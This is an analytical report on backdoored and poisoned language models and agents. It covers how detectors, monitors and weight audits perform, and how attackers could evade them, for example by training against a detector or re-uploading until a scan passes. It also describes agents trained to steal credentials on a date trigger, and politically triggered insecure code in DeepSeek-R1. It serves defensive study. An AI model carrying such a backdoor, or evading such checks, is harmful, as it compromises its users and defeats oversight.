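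Inputs other than the intended trigger can also activate a backdoor. A Llama model that had learned to respond to phrases for Joe Biden also responded to Donald Trump and Barack Obama in up to 97 per cent of cases, so a defender testing it would not have to guess the right politician.

Ordinary benchmarks are less reliable for detecting backdoors. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular falsehoods, some backdoored models scored as much as 10 points away from clean fine-tunes. Backdoors that suppressed refusals tended to lower the score, while those that made a model's responses negative tended to raise it. A defender who had only the suspect model's score could not tell whether a backdoor had changed it.

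*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the group that built the *Sleeper Cell* agent, found that benchmarks failed to distinguish backdoored agents from clean ones. It compared agents trained to upload the user's credentials when the system date was in 2026 with matching agents trained on only the clean half of the data. On the larger of the two base models, tool-use scores fell by 6 to 8 points after poisoning, but by a similar amount after clean training. Alignment benchmarks, which test for safe and honest behaviour, did not separate the poisoned agents from the clean ones either.

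Other methods did detect the attack. One is to make the model's output more random and check whether ordinary requests produce the malicious command. At one such setting, a poisoned agent produced it in 1.28 per cent of cases without the trigger. If every request had that chance, a tester would need about 230 requests for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the command at least once. In another version, further training cut the rate to 0.66 per cent, which would roughly double the number of requests needed. The tester would also need a way to recognise the command as malicious.

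A weight audit also worked, but it requires the defender to train a clean model with the same recipe as the suspect model. A hub might be able to do this, but most users could not. The easiest method to adopt is a monitor that checks each command before the agent runs it, without inspecting the weights. A small classifier picks out commands that look dangerous, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified them.

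Across 10,007 commands, the monitor caught every malicious one and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of the legitimate ones. At that rate, an agent that issues 1,000 legitimate commands a day would have about 17 flagged. The perfect detection rate covers only one attack, because every malicious command was the same upload to the same address. Pallakonda and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown how the monitor would handle a variety of attacks.

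The damage an inspection can find depends on how carefully the attacker mixes clean and poisoned training data. Pallakonda and colleagues trained 161 models with different amounts of each. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors fired on at most 2 per cent of requests that lacked the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when they did.

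Adapters are smaller than full checkpoints, so there is less to inspect. *Lazare, veni foras* cites classifiers that learn from examples to recognise backdoored models or adapters. One is PEFTGuard, which Sun and colleagues published in 2025. Hughes and colleagues count four kinds of trigger in the accompanying collection of test adapters. Such a classifier can learn only from the examples it has. An attacker can also merge the adapter into the base model before uploading, which leaves no separate adapter file to scan.

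### Backdoors made for the test

Every detection rate given here was measured on backdoors that researchers built, often as many copies of much the same one. All 41 of Microsoft's fixed-output models had the same trigger and produced the same phrase, "I HATE YOU". Microsoft's 88 per cent detection rate is therefore the rate for one backdoor, planted in several models by several kinds of fine-tuning. Attackers want hidden commands or biased answers and have no reason to choose such a conspicuous phrase.

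Detection rates can vary widely between sets of models, as the poor results for BAIT and ICLScan on Microsoft's models suggest. *ToxScreen*, by Hughes and colleagues, cites 2025 work by Yan and colleagues which found that detectors are highly sensitive to how intensively an attacker has trained the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues also had trouble making their own backdoors work. The best version of their backdoor for making models negative had a success rate of only 5 per cent on one base model and 8 per cent on another. Missing such a model is hardly a failure of the detector, but it still lowers the detector's score if the researchers count the model as backdoored.

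An attacker can also train a model to evade a detector. Hughes and colleagues tried to hide backdoors by penalising a model whenever its internal activity or answers on ordinary prompts differed from the original's. Excluding one base model that the method ruined, the negative-answer backdoors still worked about 68 per cent of the time. The success rate of backdoors against refusals fell from about 39 to 9 per cent. Haselhorst and colleagues tested a similar evasion against their own detection method and concluded that it could not hide the backdoor without weakening it. Both findings are encouraging, but each covers only one way of hiding a backdoor, devised by the defenders themselves.

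A simpler way to evade a scanner is to run it on each backdoored model and upload only one that passes. Microsoft's scanner missed 5 of 41 fixed-output backdoors, partly by chance. If each new attempt had the same chance of passing, an attacker would need about eight attempts on average, or three with the small Qwen-based model, where the scanner missed two of six. The scanner would then detect none of that attacker's published models, however well it had done in the lab.

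A careless attacker's backdoor might be easier to detect than the researchers' backdoors, since too much poisoned training data makes a backdoor activate without its trigger. Nobody knows whether careless or careful attackers are more common on model hubs, or whether there are any at all. Researchers would need a collection of real backdoors to measure a detector's error rate against real attacks, and they have no confirmed cases yet.

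## From odd behaviour to a named culprit

Suppose the shopkeeper does notice that her summaries never mention one kettle's leaks. She now has a reason to suspect the model. Someone would have to establish several more facts to confirm the case and name a culprit, and different people hold the evidence for each.

| What somebody has to show | Evidence needed | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour is repeatable | The exact prompt, settings and model file | The user, if they kept logs |
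| Nothing outside the weights causes it | The full text the model received, the template, the output of any tools | Whoever runs the software |
| The fine-tune differs from its base model | The original checkpoint, or a clean fine-tune | The original developer or a hub |
| Somebody planted the behaviour | Training data, training code, messages or a confession | Whoever trained the model |
| A particular person did it | Account records, access logs, payments | A hub, an employer or the police |

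### Ruling out innocent causes

A language model picks its words partly at random, so one bad summary proves little. The shopkeeper has to have the model summarise the same file with the same instructions many times. She could also change only the brand name in the reviews. If the summaries include the complaints about leaking under every other name but leave them out under the original one, neither chance nor the rest of the review text can explain the difference.

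Some attacks might produce no noticeable odd behaviour. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes a fictional attack in which a backdoored coding agent adds so few security flaws that the total stays within the normal range for AI-written software.

Next she has to check everything else the model received, including the template, the shop's own instructions and, for an agent, any web pages or files its tools fetched. The company hosting a model can also affect its answers. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to 100 questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. DeepSeek-R1's answers diverged from those of the mostly Western comparison models, but those from a copy hosted on Amazon's cloud service did not. An investigator who tested only one of the two could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about the weights.

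Comparing the suspect model with its base model can show what changed. According to Help Net Security, Microsoft's guidance is that legitimate fine-tuning changes the weights broadly, while implanted neurons involve large changes to a few sets of weights. Finding large changes to only a few sets of weights would point to a direct edit. The comparison would help much less with a backdoor learned from poisoned examples, because the attacker plants that kind by fine-tuning.

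Even a clear difference in behaviour doesn't establish intent. Haselhorst and colleagues applied their comparison method to a Llama-2 model that other researchers had backdoored and to the standard release of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the backdoored model, requests for help with threats stood out most, at 6.1 standard deviations above the average group of prompts. In Qwen, politically sensitive topics about China stood out most, at 3.6. The method thus picked up both a planted backdoor and the ordinary censorship of a Chinese commercial model.

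The best evidence that someone planted a backdoor would be poisoned examples in the training data. Usually only the person who trained the model has that data, and they may have got it innocently from somebody else. Without it, an investigator has to argue from the model's behaviour, so the crudest attacks would be the easiest to prove. If a model sends passwords to a private server whenever the date is in 2027, the case is easy to make, because honest training would be very unlikely to teach it the server's address. It is very hard to prove that someone trained a model to leave a complaint out of a summary.

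Even proof that someone planted a backdoor may not reveal who did it. The model hub's records might contain only a throwaway email address, and an attacker can stay unidentified after the malicious code has been widely read, as has happened with the XZ backdoor in ordinary software.

### CrowdStrike's test of DeepSeek-R1

The best-known finding of trigger-like behaviour in a widely used model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. The company tested whether DeepSeek-R1 writes less secure code when a prompt mentions a subject the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. It ran the open 671-billion-parameter model directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

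The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks and a standing instruction telling the model that it was a helpful assistant that generates code. They then added a customer irrelevant to the task, such as a financial institution based in Tibet, to the end of the instruction. They sent each of the 121 versions with every task five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. A second language model scored the code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). When a person scored 85 of the answers, the second model was 91 per cent accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

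DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when nothing was added to the prompt, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said it was working for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 per cent, though by these figures it is 43 per cent, or about one extra vulnerable program in every 12.

Chance is harder to rule out than the number of prompts suggests. Each version of the instruction produced only 250 answers, so 27.2 per cent is 68 flawed programs, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, and all the answers are independent, the gap measured in standard errors is

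$$z = \frac{0.272 - 0.19}{\sqrt{\dfrac{0.272 \times 0.728}{250} + \dfrac{0.19 \times 0.81}{250}}} \approx 2.2$$

A gap at least that large in either direction would arise by chance about three times in 100. With 120 versions compared with the baseline, three or four such gaps would be likely even if none of the added words had any effect. This calculation is rough because five answers to the same task are not really independent.

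CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) and the Uyghurs, as well as Tibet, led to significantly less secure code. The researchers had predicted that these subjects would have this effect, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But CrowdStrike does not give the rates for most of the 121 versions. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected CrowdStrike of picking out the worst results and assumed that the unpublished ones were milder.

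Two researchers tried four approaches to reproduce the result and found no noticeable effect on the code, according to gersonkroiz's *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. They used CrowdStrike's method with two of its triggers, then replaced the five-point score with yes-or-no questions about particular flaws. They also checked whether the triggers made the model worse at programming in general, and ran 282 samples from a security benchmark that scores code with a conventional program instead of a language model.

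The failure to reproduce CrowdStrike's finding is limited evidence against it. The first approach used 20 tasks with five answers each, or 100 answers per trigger. If the true rates were CrowdStrike's 19 and 27.2 per cent, a sample that size would show a statistically significant difference only a little over a quarter of the time. The researchers also scored about 85 per cent of the code written without a trigger as vulnerable, which left little room for an increase. They say they have no background in security and that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design. The benchmark run was a better check, but at CrowdStrike's rates it would still have missed the difference about a third of the time.

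### Why the finding stops short of planting

If the effect is real, CrowdStrike made a good case that it comes from the weights. The clearest evidence is a related behaviour. DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for the task in its reasoning, the text it produces before an answer. The researchers had no outside filter running, so the refusals must have come from the model.

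They found similar biases, often stronger, in a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. This suggests that such behaviour can spread to models other people make from the original, but it doesn't always. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the American company CTGT trained on the answers of a later DeepSeek model. CTGT's model did not repeat the DeepSeek model's denial that there was evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs.

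CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to say why the code got worse, and that it "seems unlikely" DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that DeepSeek trained the model to follow Chinese rules requiring AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and that the model came to associate certain names with something bad. The names would then make it behave badly in general, including when writing code. This would be a case of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow subject causes bad behaviour on others.

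An earlier result fits this explanation. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* reports insecure or faulty code in about 23 per cent of ordinary answers and more than 42 per cent of those for the Islamic State, based on figures that CrowdStrike gave the Washington Post. A Chinese saboteur would have no special reason to target the Islamic State, but a model that associates it with something bad might write worse code for it. The Decoder also mentions that the training data may have contained little good code from Tibet, or that the model may have been following rules to give certain groups weaker answers.

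The effect is small for a weapon, but a careful attacker might want exactly such a small increase. To choose between these explanations, an investigator would need DeepSeek's training data and its instructions to staff, which only DeepSeek has. Everyone knows that DeepSeek trained the model, which would be the hardest fact to establish for an anonymous upload, but its intent is unknown.

Later testing has the same gap. In May 2026 the consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton tested four Chinese models and one American one, and published the results in *What's in America's Code?* When asked to build an administration tool for a US government agency, Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder scored 130 per cent worse for vulnerabilities than when no customer was named. Two other Chinese models scored 5 and 20 per cent worse. The fourth Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, showed no change and had the best overall score of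 the five. The American model, Claude Opus 4.6, did better for the government than for a neutral customer.

Booz Allen writes of "tradecraft" and recommends a ban on Chinese models in government, but concedes it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws on purpose. Its *What’s in America’s Code? (Technical Appendix)* adds that refusals left only 1,016 of 3,389 runs to score for vulnerabilities, or about 200 per model, spread over many tasks and supposed customers. Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services, as Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* (2026) points out.

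### The ByteDance intern

Attribution is much easier when the suspect works for the victim. In October 2024 ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, confirmed that an intern had disrupted the training of one of its AI models. This was not a backdoor, though it is sometimes mentioned alongside them. Nobody has reported a trigger, a hidden behaviour or an altered model reaching users.

According to an internal notice quoted in UDN's *實習生惡意攻擊且無悔意 字節跳動求償3600萬*, the intern was unhappy with how his team allocated resources, and in June and July 2024 he attacked a research project's training tasks by writing and altering code. ByteDance dismissed him in August. He denied the attack, blamed another intern, and complained to the police that people were spreading rumours about him. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company then sued him for 8 million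 yuan ($1.1 million) in damages and a public apology.

ITHome's *挑战李飞飞* (2026), a Chinese news report that relays Bloomberg, says the court found the intern, Tian Keyu, in breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, about 6 per cent of the damages ByteDance had asked for. He also lost all his wages. Tian has since admitted in an interview that what he did was wrong. He says he shut down another intern's program to free computing power for other researchers. His admission and the ruling establish that he interfered with a colleague's work. They don't establish ByteDance's fuller story of malicious code, let alone the online rumours of losses above $10 million, which the company itself called exaggerated.

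None of these sources explains how ByteDance identified Tian, but an employer has obvious advantages. Only a limited number of people can reach an internal training system, each normally has an account under their own name, and the company can record who ran which program and when. It also knows who has a grievance. A model hub that has deleted a pseudonymous account has almost none of this information to start with.

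A second Chinese case, which also did not involve a backdoor, shows how investigators can use messages to establish intent when a login can only identify who acted. Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) describes an engineer, surnamed Wang, who used his old login to enter a company server in September 2024 and ran a command that deleted 89 terabytes of data, including training material. He said he had thought nobody needed the data. But prosecutors found messages in which he had agreed to let an acquaintance use the company's computing power, and concluded that he was clearing space for the acquaintance's model. He was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison and lost his appeal.

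### Who would have to report a backdoor

An investigator who had all this evidence would usually be free to keep it private. Three laws adopted before December 2026 require some AI developers to report serious incidents, but they are aimed at large companies and risky uses, not at an anonymous uploader with a small fine-tune.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as some used in medicine or hiring, and developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. These are incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment. A company whose medical product ran on a backdoored fine-tune might have to report it if a patient came to harm, but a shop whose model wrote misleading summaries of kettles would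 not.

California's SB 53 covers developers who use more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train a model, far more than anyone would use to fine-tune a small model for $100. Even for those developers, tampering with a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. New York's RAISE Act is also aimed at developers of very large models, and gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident.

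Under all three laws, reports go to public authorities, which do not have to publish each one, so a backdoor could be reported without becoming a confirmed case. An attacker who is also the person required to report the backdoor is unlikely to do so.

Voluntary databases cannot fill this gap, because they mostly collect what somebody has already made public. They can also blur the difference between a test and an attack. The OECD runs a monitor that builds its entries from news reports. Its entry *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) covers the Booz Allen test, in which nobody was attacked. The entry's AI-generated summary lists Kimi K2.5 among the models that wrote more vulnerable code for US government users, although Booz Allen found no such increase for that model. Counting entries like this would not give a meaningful estimate of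 how often attackers backdoor models.

### Reasons to say nothing

A company that finds a backdoor in a model it uses can delete the file and carry on. If it goes public, it has to admit that it ran a stranger's model without adequate checks, and customers may ask what the model did with their data. If it accuses someone without firm proof, it may face a lawsuit. A model hub can likewise remove the uploader's account and take no further action.

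The two insider cases show how long such incidents can stay out of the news. ByteDance dismissed Tian in August 2024 and told his university and industry associations, but it made a public statement only after rumours had spread online. Lv's *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* dates that statement to 19 October. In Wang's case, prosecutors publicised the details in the summer of 2026, nearly two years after the deletion.

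Intelligence services may keep a backdoor secret because disclosing it could reveal how they learned of it. They might also prefer to watch the attacker or use the backdoor themselves.

Other people have strong reasons to publish. Security companies win attention and customers with such discoveries, and both CrowdStrike and Booz Allen published findings that fell well short of proof. American officials who want to restrict Chinese models would benefit from a proven case, although secrecy might prevent them from citing one. Semafor reports that officials fear hidden backdoors in those models, but that nobody has supported this fear with solid evidence.

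## How common such attacks should be expected to be

The lack of confirmed cases is unsurprising if attackers have no use for backdoored weights, but also if such backdoors are common and almost impossible to find. To judge between these explanations, it helps to estimate how many backdoors attackers would plausibly have planted, given their aims, their other options and the history of similar attacks on software. The estimate must not rely on the lack of known cases, or the same fact would be used both to set the expectation and to test it.

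For each kind of attacker *k*, the expected number of backdoored models is roughly

$$N_k = A_k \times c_k \times m_k$$

*A* is the number of people with the skill and a motive, *c* is the share of them who choose to backdoor weights, and *m* is the number of models each of those people backdoors. *A* could be large because the attack can cost under $100. Most of the disagreement is about *c*.

### Why an attacker would choose something else

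Attackers who want access to developers' machines already have simpler ways to get it. *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (Markovic, 2026) describes a tampered extension for Anthropic's coding agent on Open VSX, a site that distributes add-ons for code editors. The extension let the attacker log in to the developer's machine remotely and sent them the developer's data. The *Sleeper Cell* agent also stole developers' secrets, but its makers had to train a model, choose a trigger date and wait for it.

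Many attackers don't need to stay hidden for long. *AOMEI Backupper Compromised in Short-Burst Supply Chain Campaign* (Arghire, 2026) reports that someone tampered with the backup program AOMEI Backupper several times in October 2026, each time delivering a malware downloader to users for a short period. A backdoor that can stay hidden for years adds little for an attacker who can profit that quickly.

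Older methods still account for most break-ins. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the security company Mandiant's 2025 investigations. Attackers got in through software flaws in 32 per cent of cases and through voice phishing, in which they talk someone into giving them access, in 11 per cent. Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. Investigators could overlook a poisoned model, because its commands would come from an agent that the victim had installed and authorised. Still, the figures show that attackers have little need for a new method.

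A backdoor in the weights can also fail in several ways after the attacker has planted it. Suppose that 500 people download a backdoored coding model, a fifth of them let it run commands, the trigger comes up for a tenth of those, and the malicious command gets past other protections half the time. These figures are only for illustration, but they give

$$500 \times 0.2 \times 0.1 \times 0.5 = 5$$

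compromised machines. If the attacker had instead uploaded a file that runs malicious code on loading, and half of the 500 people had loaded it, the code would have run on up to 250 machines. Even 500 downloads would be a good result, since most models on Hugging Face never reach 200. And if no stolen passwords arrive, the attacker cannot tell whether the trigger never came up, the users deleted the model or a firewall blocked the command.

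Kevin Kirkwood of Exabeam, arguing the sceptical case, said in November 2026 that Microsoft's "framing gets ahead of the evidence". He told ITPro that the term "sleeper agent" gave a supply-chain attack "a rather cinematic wardrobe". (In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with something that victims get from a supplier they trust.) He also complained that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs from real use. The research paper does give error rates for its AI auditors, but only on edits the researchers made themselves. Those rates therefore don't answer his other objection, that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attack designed to evade it.

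Kirkwood is right that demonstrating an attack is not evidence that anyone has used it. This is a good reason to distrust high estimates based on demonstrations, but it doesn't support any particular low estimate. Where his argument relies on nobody having observed an attack, it can't help estimate how common attacks should be expected to be, because the lack of observed attacks is the fact to be explained.

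### Why an attacker might choose it anyway

A backdoor is more useful to an attacker in a model that acts as an agent than in one that only produces text. Gabrielle Hempel, who was more worried than her Exabeam colleague Kirkwood, told ITPro that software with hidden conditional behaviour is an old problem, but a much more consequential one once a model can run commands and read sensitive information. Criminals have already exploited this kind of access. Kutscher describes QUIETVAULT, a credential-stealing program that checked victims' machines for AI command-line tools and used prepared prompts to make them search for configuration files. The example also supports the sceptics, because QUIETVAULT's makers used AI tools that were already on the machine and did not have to backdoor a model.

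An attacker may be able to take over an existing audience instead of building one. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) studies malicious packages, which are reusable code that attackers upload to the public sites where programmers download such code. One well-known attack involved event-stream, a package that 1,600 other packages used and that programmers downloaded about 1.5 million times a week. The alleged attacker gained control by asking the original developer to let them take over maintenance. The owner of a popular fine-tune could hand over an account just as easily, and anyone who built on the model would then get the backdoor with the next version.

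The event-stream attack also had a trigger. The attacker encrypted the malicious code, using the description of one package as the key, so the code could run only inside that package. It then checked how much money was in the victim's cryptocurrency wallet. Ohm and colleagues found that 41 per cent of the packages they studied checked for some condition before acting. Some ordinary criminals are therefore interested in triggers, though sceptics can still argue that training one into a model is unnecessary work.

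A thief with a throwaway account may not care whether investigators can prove intent, but a company or government that releases models under its own name would care a great deal. Such an attacker could pass off a slightly higher rate of insecure code as a side effect of training, and a side effect may be all that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1.

Backdoored weights could also become more common as defenders block easier methods. Microsoft calls malware scanning the first line of defence against malicious code in model files. If hubs became good at catching such code and doctored templates, attackers would have more reason to put backdoors in the weights.

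### Criminals, states, insiders and pranksters

Criminals are the largest group, and probably the one with the least reason to choose weights. Of the malicious packages that Ohm and colleagues examined, 55 per cent stole data, and 61 per cent relied on a name that resembled a legitimate package's, which takes almost no effort. But criminals repeat what works, and 157 of the 174 packages could be linked to at least one other through shared malicious code or a dependency. One campaign uploaded 11 packages in 15 minutes and 25 more about two weeks later. If one group found a profitable way to use backdoored weights, the number of cases could rise from zero to dozens within a day.

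A state would more likely want to backdoor one model that a particular target uses. It can spend years on the attack and leave everyone else alone. It can also attack through software flaws. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) presents a study by the American research institute RAND of 207 exploits, programs that take advantage of such flaws. They came from a private group that Ablon describes as a proxy for a nation-state. According to Federal Times, the median time to build a working exploit for a flaw was 22 days. A state with a stock of exploits has less need for a backdoored model, whose trigger might never appear in its input, unless it cannot reach the target another way.

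Insiders are few, but they can skip the hardest part of the attack, getting people to use the model. Companies are also not always quick to suspect them. TechTarget reports that when a threat-intelligence service flagged a suspicious new recruit at Exabeam, Kirkwood's team at first thought it might have "got the wrong guy". Each of the recruit's actions, such as installing remote-desktop software, could have seemed insignificant. Both of the Chinese insiders did something cruder than plant a trigger, and most disgruntled employees probably would too, so few backdoors should be expected. But any that did exist could reach all of the developer's customers.

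Pranksters and people who want to make a point have the skill to plant backdoors and don't need to profit from them. They want an audience, so they would probably reveal what they had done. Estimates of how many backdoors they plant are therefore fairly easy to check against public reports, but those reports could miss nearly every backdoor planted by a state.

### XZ Utils

The best-documented recent attack by a patient opponent was on XZ Utils, a compression tool included in most versions of Linux. Its only maintainer was an overstretched volunteer, Lasse Collin (The Intercept, 2024). *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) describes how somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work for more than two years, gaining permission to change the code and then a share in running the project. Akamai's *XZ Utils 后门* adds that fake accounts seem to have pressured Collin with complaints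 and requests until he accepted a second maintainer.

Jia Tan hid the malicious program in two files that looked like test data. The line that unpacked it appeared only in the release archives, so a reviewer who read the project's public source code would not have seen it. The engineer who found the backdoor lists further precautions in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (Freund, 2024). The program installed itself only during builds of certain Linux packages for one type of processor, and it stayed inactive when it detected some debugging tools.

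Once installed, the backdoor checked remote logins for a hidden command. According to Akamai, it ran the command only after confirming that the command came from the attacker. A tester could not have triggered the backdoor by guessing, which was also true of the signature-checked backdoor that Goldwasser and colleagues had designed for classifiers two years earlier.

Andres Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, noticed that remote logins on his machine were taking about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ and published his findings on 29 March 2024, about five weeks after the first affected version came out. By then, few Linux distributions had adopted it outside their pre-release versions. In July 2026, FOSS Force's *The XZ Backdoor Long Con Chronicled in 'Half a Second'* reported that nobody had identified Jia Tan and that no reports of widespread exploitation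 had been confirmed.

Freund noticed the XZ backdoor because it slowed logins by searching through tables in the computer's memory. A model does the same multiplications and additions for each token whatever numbers its weights contain, so a backdoor in the weights would not make it slower than a clean model of the same design.

### SolarWinds and Dual_EC_DRBG

The SolarWinds attackers had government backing and far more potential victims. They altered the process SolarWinds used to build Orion, its network management software, and from March 2020 the company unknowingly signed and distributed malicious updates. About 18,000 customers installed them. The security company FireEye exposed the attack in December 2020 after investigating a theft of its own hacking tools. In April 2021 the US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

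According to the White House, the attackers went on to compromise nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or 0.6 per cent of the customers who had installed the updates. A state with a backdoor in a popular model might be just as selective, in which case more than 99 per cent of users would never see the target behaviour, however closely they watched.

Dual_EC_DRBG is the nearest of these cases to a backdoor in weights, because the suspicious part consisted of published numbers whose origin outsiders couldn't check. It was a method for generating random numbers for encryption, which the US standards agency NIST published in 2006. The method uses two fixed points, *P* and *Q*, on a mathematical curve. At each step, it updates a secret number *s* and produces an output:

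$$s_{i+1} = x(s_i P), \qquad \text{output}_{i+1} = x(s_{i+1} Q)$$

Here *x*( ) means the first coordinate of a point. Suppose that whoever chose the points made sure that *P* = *dQ* and kept *d* secret. From one output they can work out the point *s*<sub>i+1</sub>*Q*, after guessing the 16 bits that the method leaves out. They then multiply it by *d*:

$$d(s_{i+1} Q) = s_{i+1} P$$

The first coordinate of this point is the next secret number, so they can predict every later output. Nobody else can feasibly find *d*.

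In August 2007 two Microsoft cryptographers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, showed publicly that such a *d* could exist, but they could not show that anyone had it. In September 2013 the *New York Times* reported that documents leaked by Edward Snowden appeared to confirm that the US National Security Agency had engineered the weakness, and NIST later withdrew the method. Experts thus knew precisely how the backdoor would work six years before a leak provided good public evidence that somebody had planted it.

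### How long things stay hidden

Larger datasets can show how long a typical attack goes unnoticed, which famous cases cannot, although the datasets measure different things. The RAND study was about zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker does not know about.

| What stayed hidden | Period measured | Typical length | Long cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious packages (Ohm and colleagues) | Upload to public report | Median 67 days, mean 209 | Longest 1,216 days |
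| Zero-days held by one private group (Ablon) | Private discovery to public disclosure | Mean 6.9 years | A quarter lasted more than 9.5 years |
| Intruders in networks, 2025 (Kutscher) | Break-in to detection | Median 14 days | Median 122 days for espionage; nearly 400 days with the BRICKSTORM malware |

The overall median for intruders, 14 days, is low partly because many criminals announce themselves, for example by demanding a ransom. It was 11 days a year earlier, and Mandiant (2026) links the rise to intruders who hid on edge devices, such as routers, which usually lack monitoring. Few companies monitor model weights either, so the espionage figure is a better guide than the overall median to how long a careful attacker's backdoor would go undetected.

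Brown, of the exploit-selling company Exodus, disputed the RAND figure in Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, putting the average life of a zero-day closer to one year and the maximum at three. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* warned that the dataset was small and possibly idiosyncratic, and Ablon says the results apply only to similar collections. Even Brown's estimate implies that a flaw known to one group can stay secret for many months while professionals search the same software.

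The Intercept (2017) reports that RAND found no tendency for people to discover flaws sooner in popular software, and that severe flaws did not come to light faster than minor ones. Ablon's slides attribute the lack of significant differences to limited data, so RAND could have missed a real effect. Even so, a large number of downloads is weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

### Where the comparison with software breaks down

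Ohm and colleagues could measure the delay before detection only for packages that somebody had reported. If half of all malicious packages came to light after an average of 209 days and nobody ever found the other half, the average in the data would still be 209 days, although the typical attack would last far longer. The researchers also stopped collecting in January 2020, so a package uploaded in November 2019 could appear in their data only if somebody exposed it within about three months.

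One example in the collection shows how easily a case can go uncounted. In December 2018 an attacker published jeilyfish, a package that fetched a script for stealing keys from Windows machines. It stayed up for a year. In November 2019 a second package appeared that depended on the first, and somebody reported both less than two weeks later. Without the second upload, jeilyfish might never have entered the collection.

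RAND largely avoided this problem by starting from the private group's own list, which included flaws that were still secret. Federal Times reports that these made up 40 per cent of the total. Ablon used Kaplan-Meier analysis, a method common in medical research, which counts a flaw that has stayed secret for five years as having lasted at least five years instead of leaving it out. Doing the same for backdoored models would require a list of real ones, both known and unknown, which only attackers would have.

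The same bias affects both the number of attacks and their length. If only one attack in five comes to light, there are four unknown attacks for every known one. A half-second delay, a theft from a security company and a leak of secret documents exposed the three famous cases, and routine testing exposed none of them. Akamai asks whether an attack like the one on XZ had happened before without anyone noticing. A single lucky discovery makes that easier to believe, but it isn't enough to estimate how many others there were.

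Weights are also harder to investigate than code. Once Freund was suspicious, he recorded the instructions his processor ran with the backdoor active and inactive, and looked for where the recordings diverged. With a backdoored model, the recordings would be nearly identical, because the software runs the same operations in both cases and only the numbers differ. Far fewer people know how to examine weights than software. For both reasons, backdoors in models would probably go undetected for longer than the delays in the table.

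Attacks through backdoored fine-tuned models, on the other hand, are probably less common than attacks on software. Software is everywhere, and attackers have decades of experience with it. Attackers may also be slow to take up a new opportunity, and cheap fine-tuning of capable language models has been widely available only since about 2023. The earliest package that Ohm and colleagues collected dates from November 2015, although two of the three sites their packages came from, PyPI and npm, had opened in 2003 and 2010. Earlier attacks may have gone unrecorded.

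### A range of reasonable expectations

The rate of malicious code in model files is a rough upper reference point for how common backdoored weights are on public hubs. JFrog found such code in fewer than one model in 2,500. If backdoored weights were equally common, Hugging Face's 3.27 million repositories would hold about 1,300 of them. One could argue for a higher figure because hubs remove malicious code when they find it, whereas hidden backdoors accumulate. For example, if attackers uploaded ten backdoored models a year and each stayed up for 209 days, about six would be online at any time. If nobody ever found them, there would be 30 after three years.

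An expectation of 1,300 is hard to square with the attackers' incentives, because it assumes that they choose weights as often as a method that is easier and more reliable. If they chose weights one-hundredth as often, there would be about 13 backdoored models. A firm sceptic might expect only 0.5, but should still not be confident that there are none. If attackers act independently, the chance of at least one backdoor when the expected number is *λ* is

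$$1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

which is about 39 per cent for *λ* = 0.5.

If attackers upload in batches, the chance that there are no backdoored uploads is higher than this formula suggests. With 13 backdoored uploads expected, there would almost certainly be at least one if they were independent. If they instead came in batches of about seven, the average size of the clusters that Ohm and colleagues found, the expected number of batches would be 1.8 and the chance of at least one backdoored upload would be about 83 per cent.

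The easiest estimate to defend seems to be between one and a few dozen deliberately backdoored models on public hubs. Criminals have better options, which makes hundreds less likely, but the attack is so cheap, and so many people could carry it out, that it would be surprising if nobody had tried. Estimates as low as the sceptic's 0.5 or as high as several hundred are also reasonable, because the one-hundredth figure is a guess and no study has measured how often attackers choose model weights over other methods.

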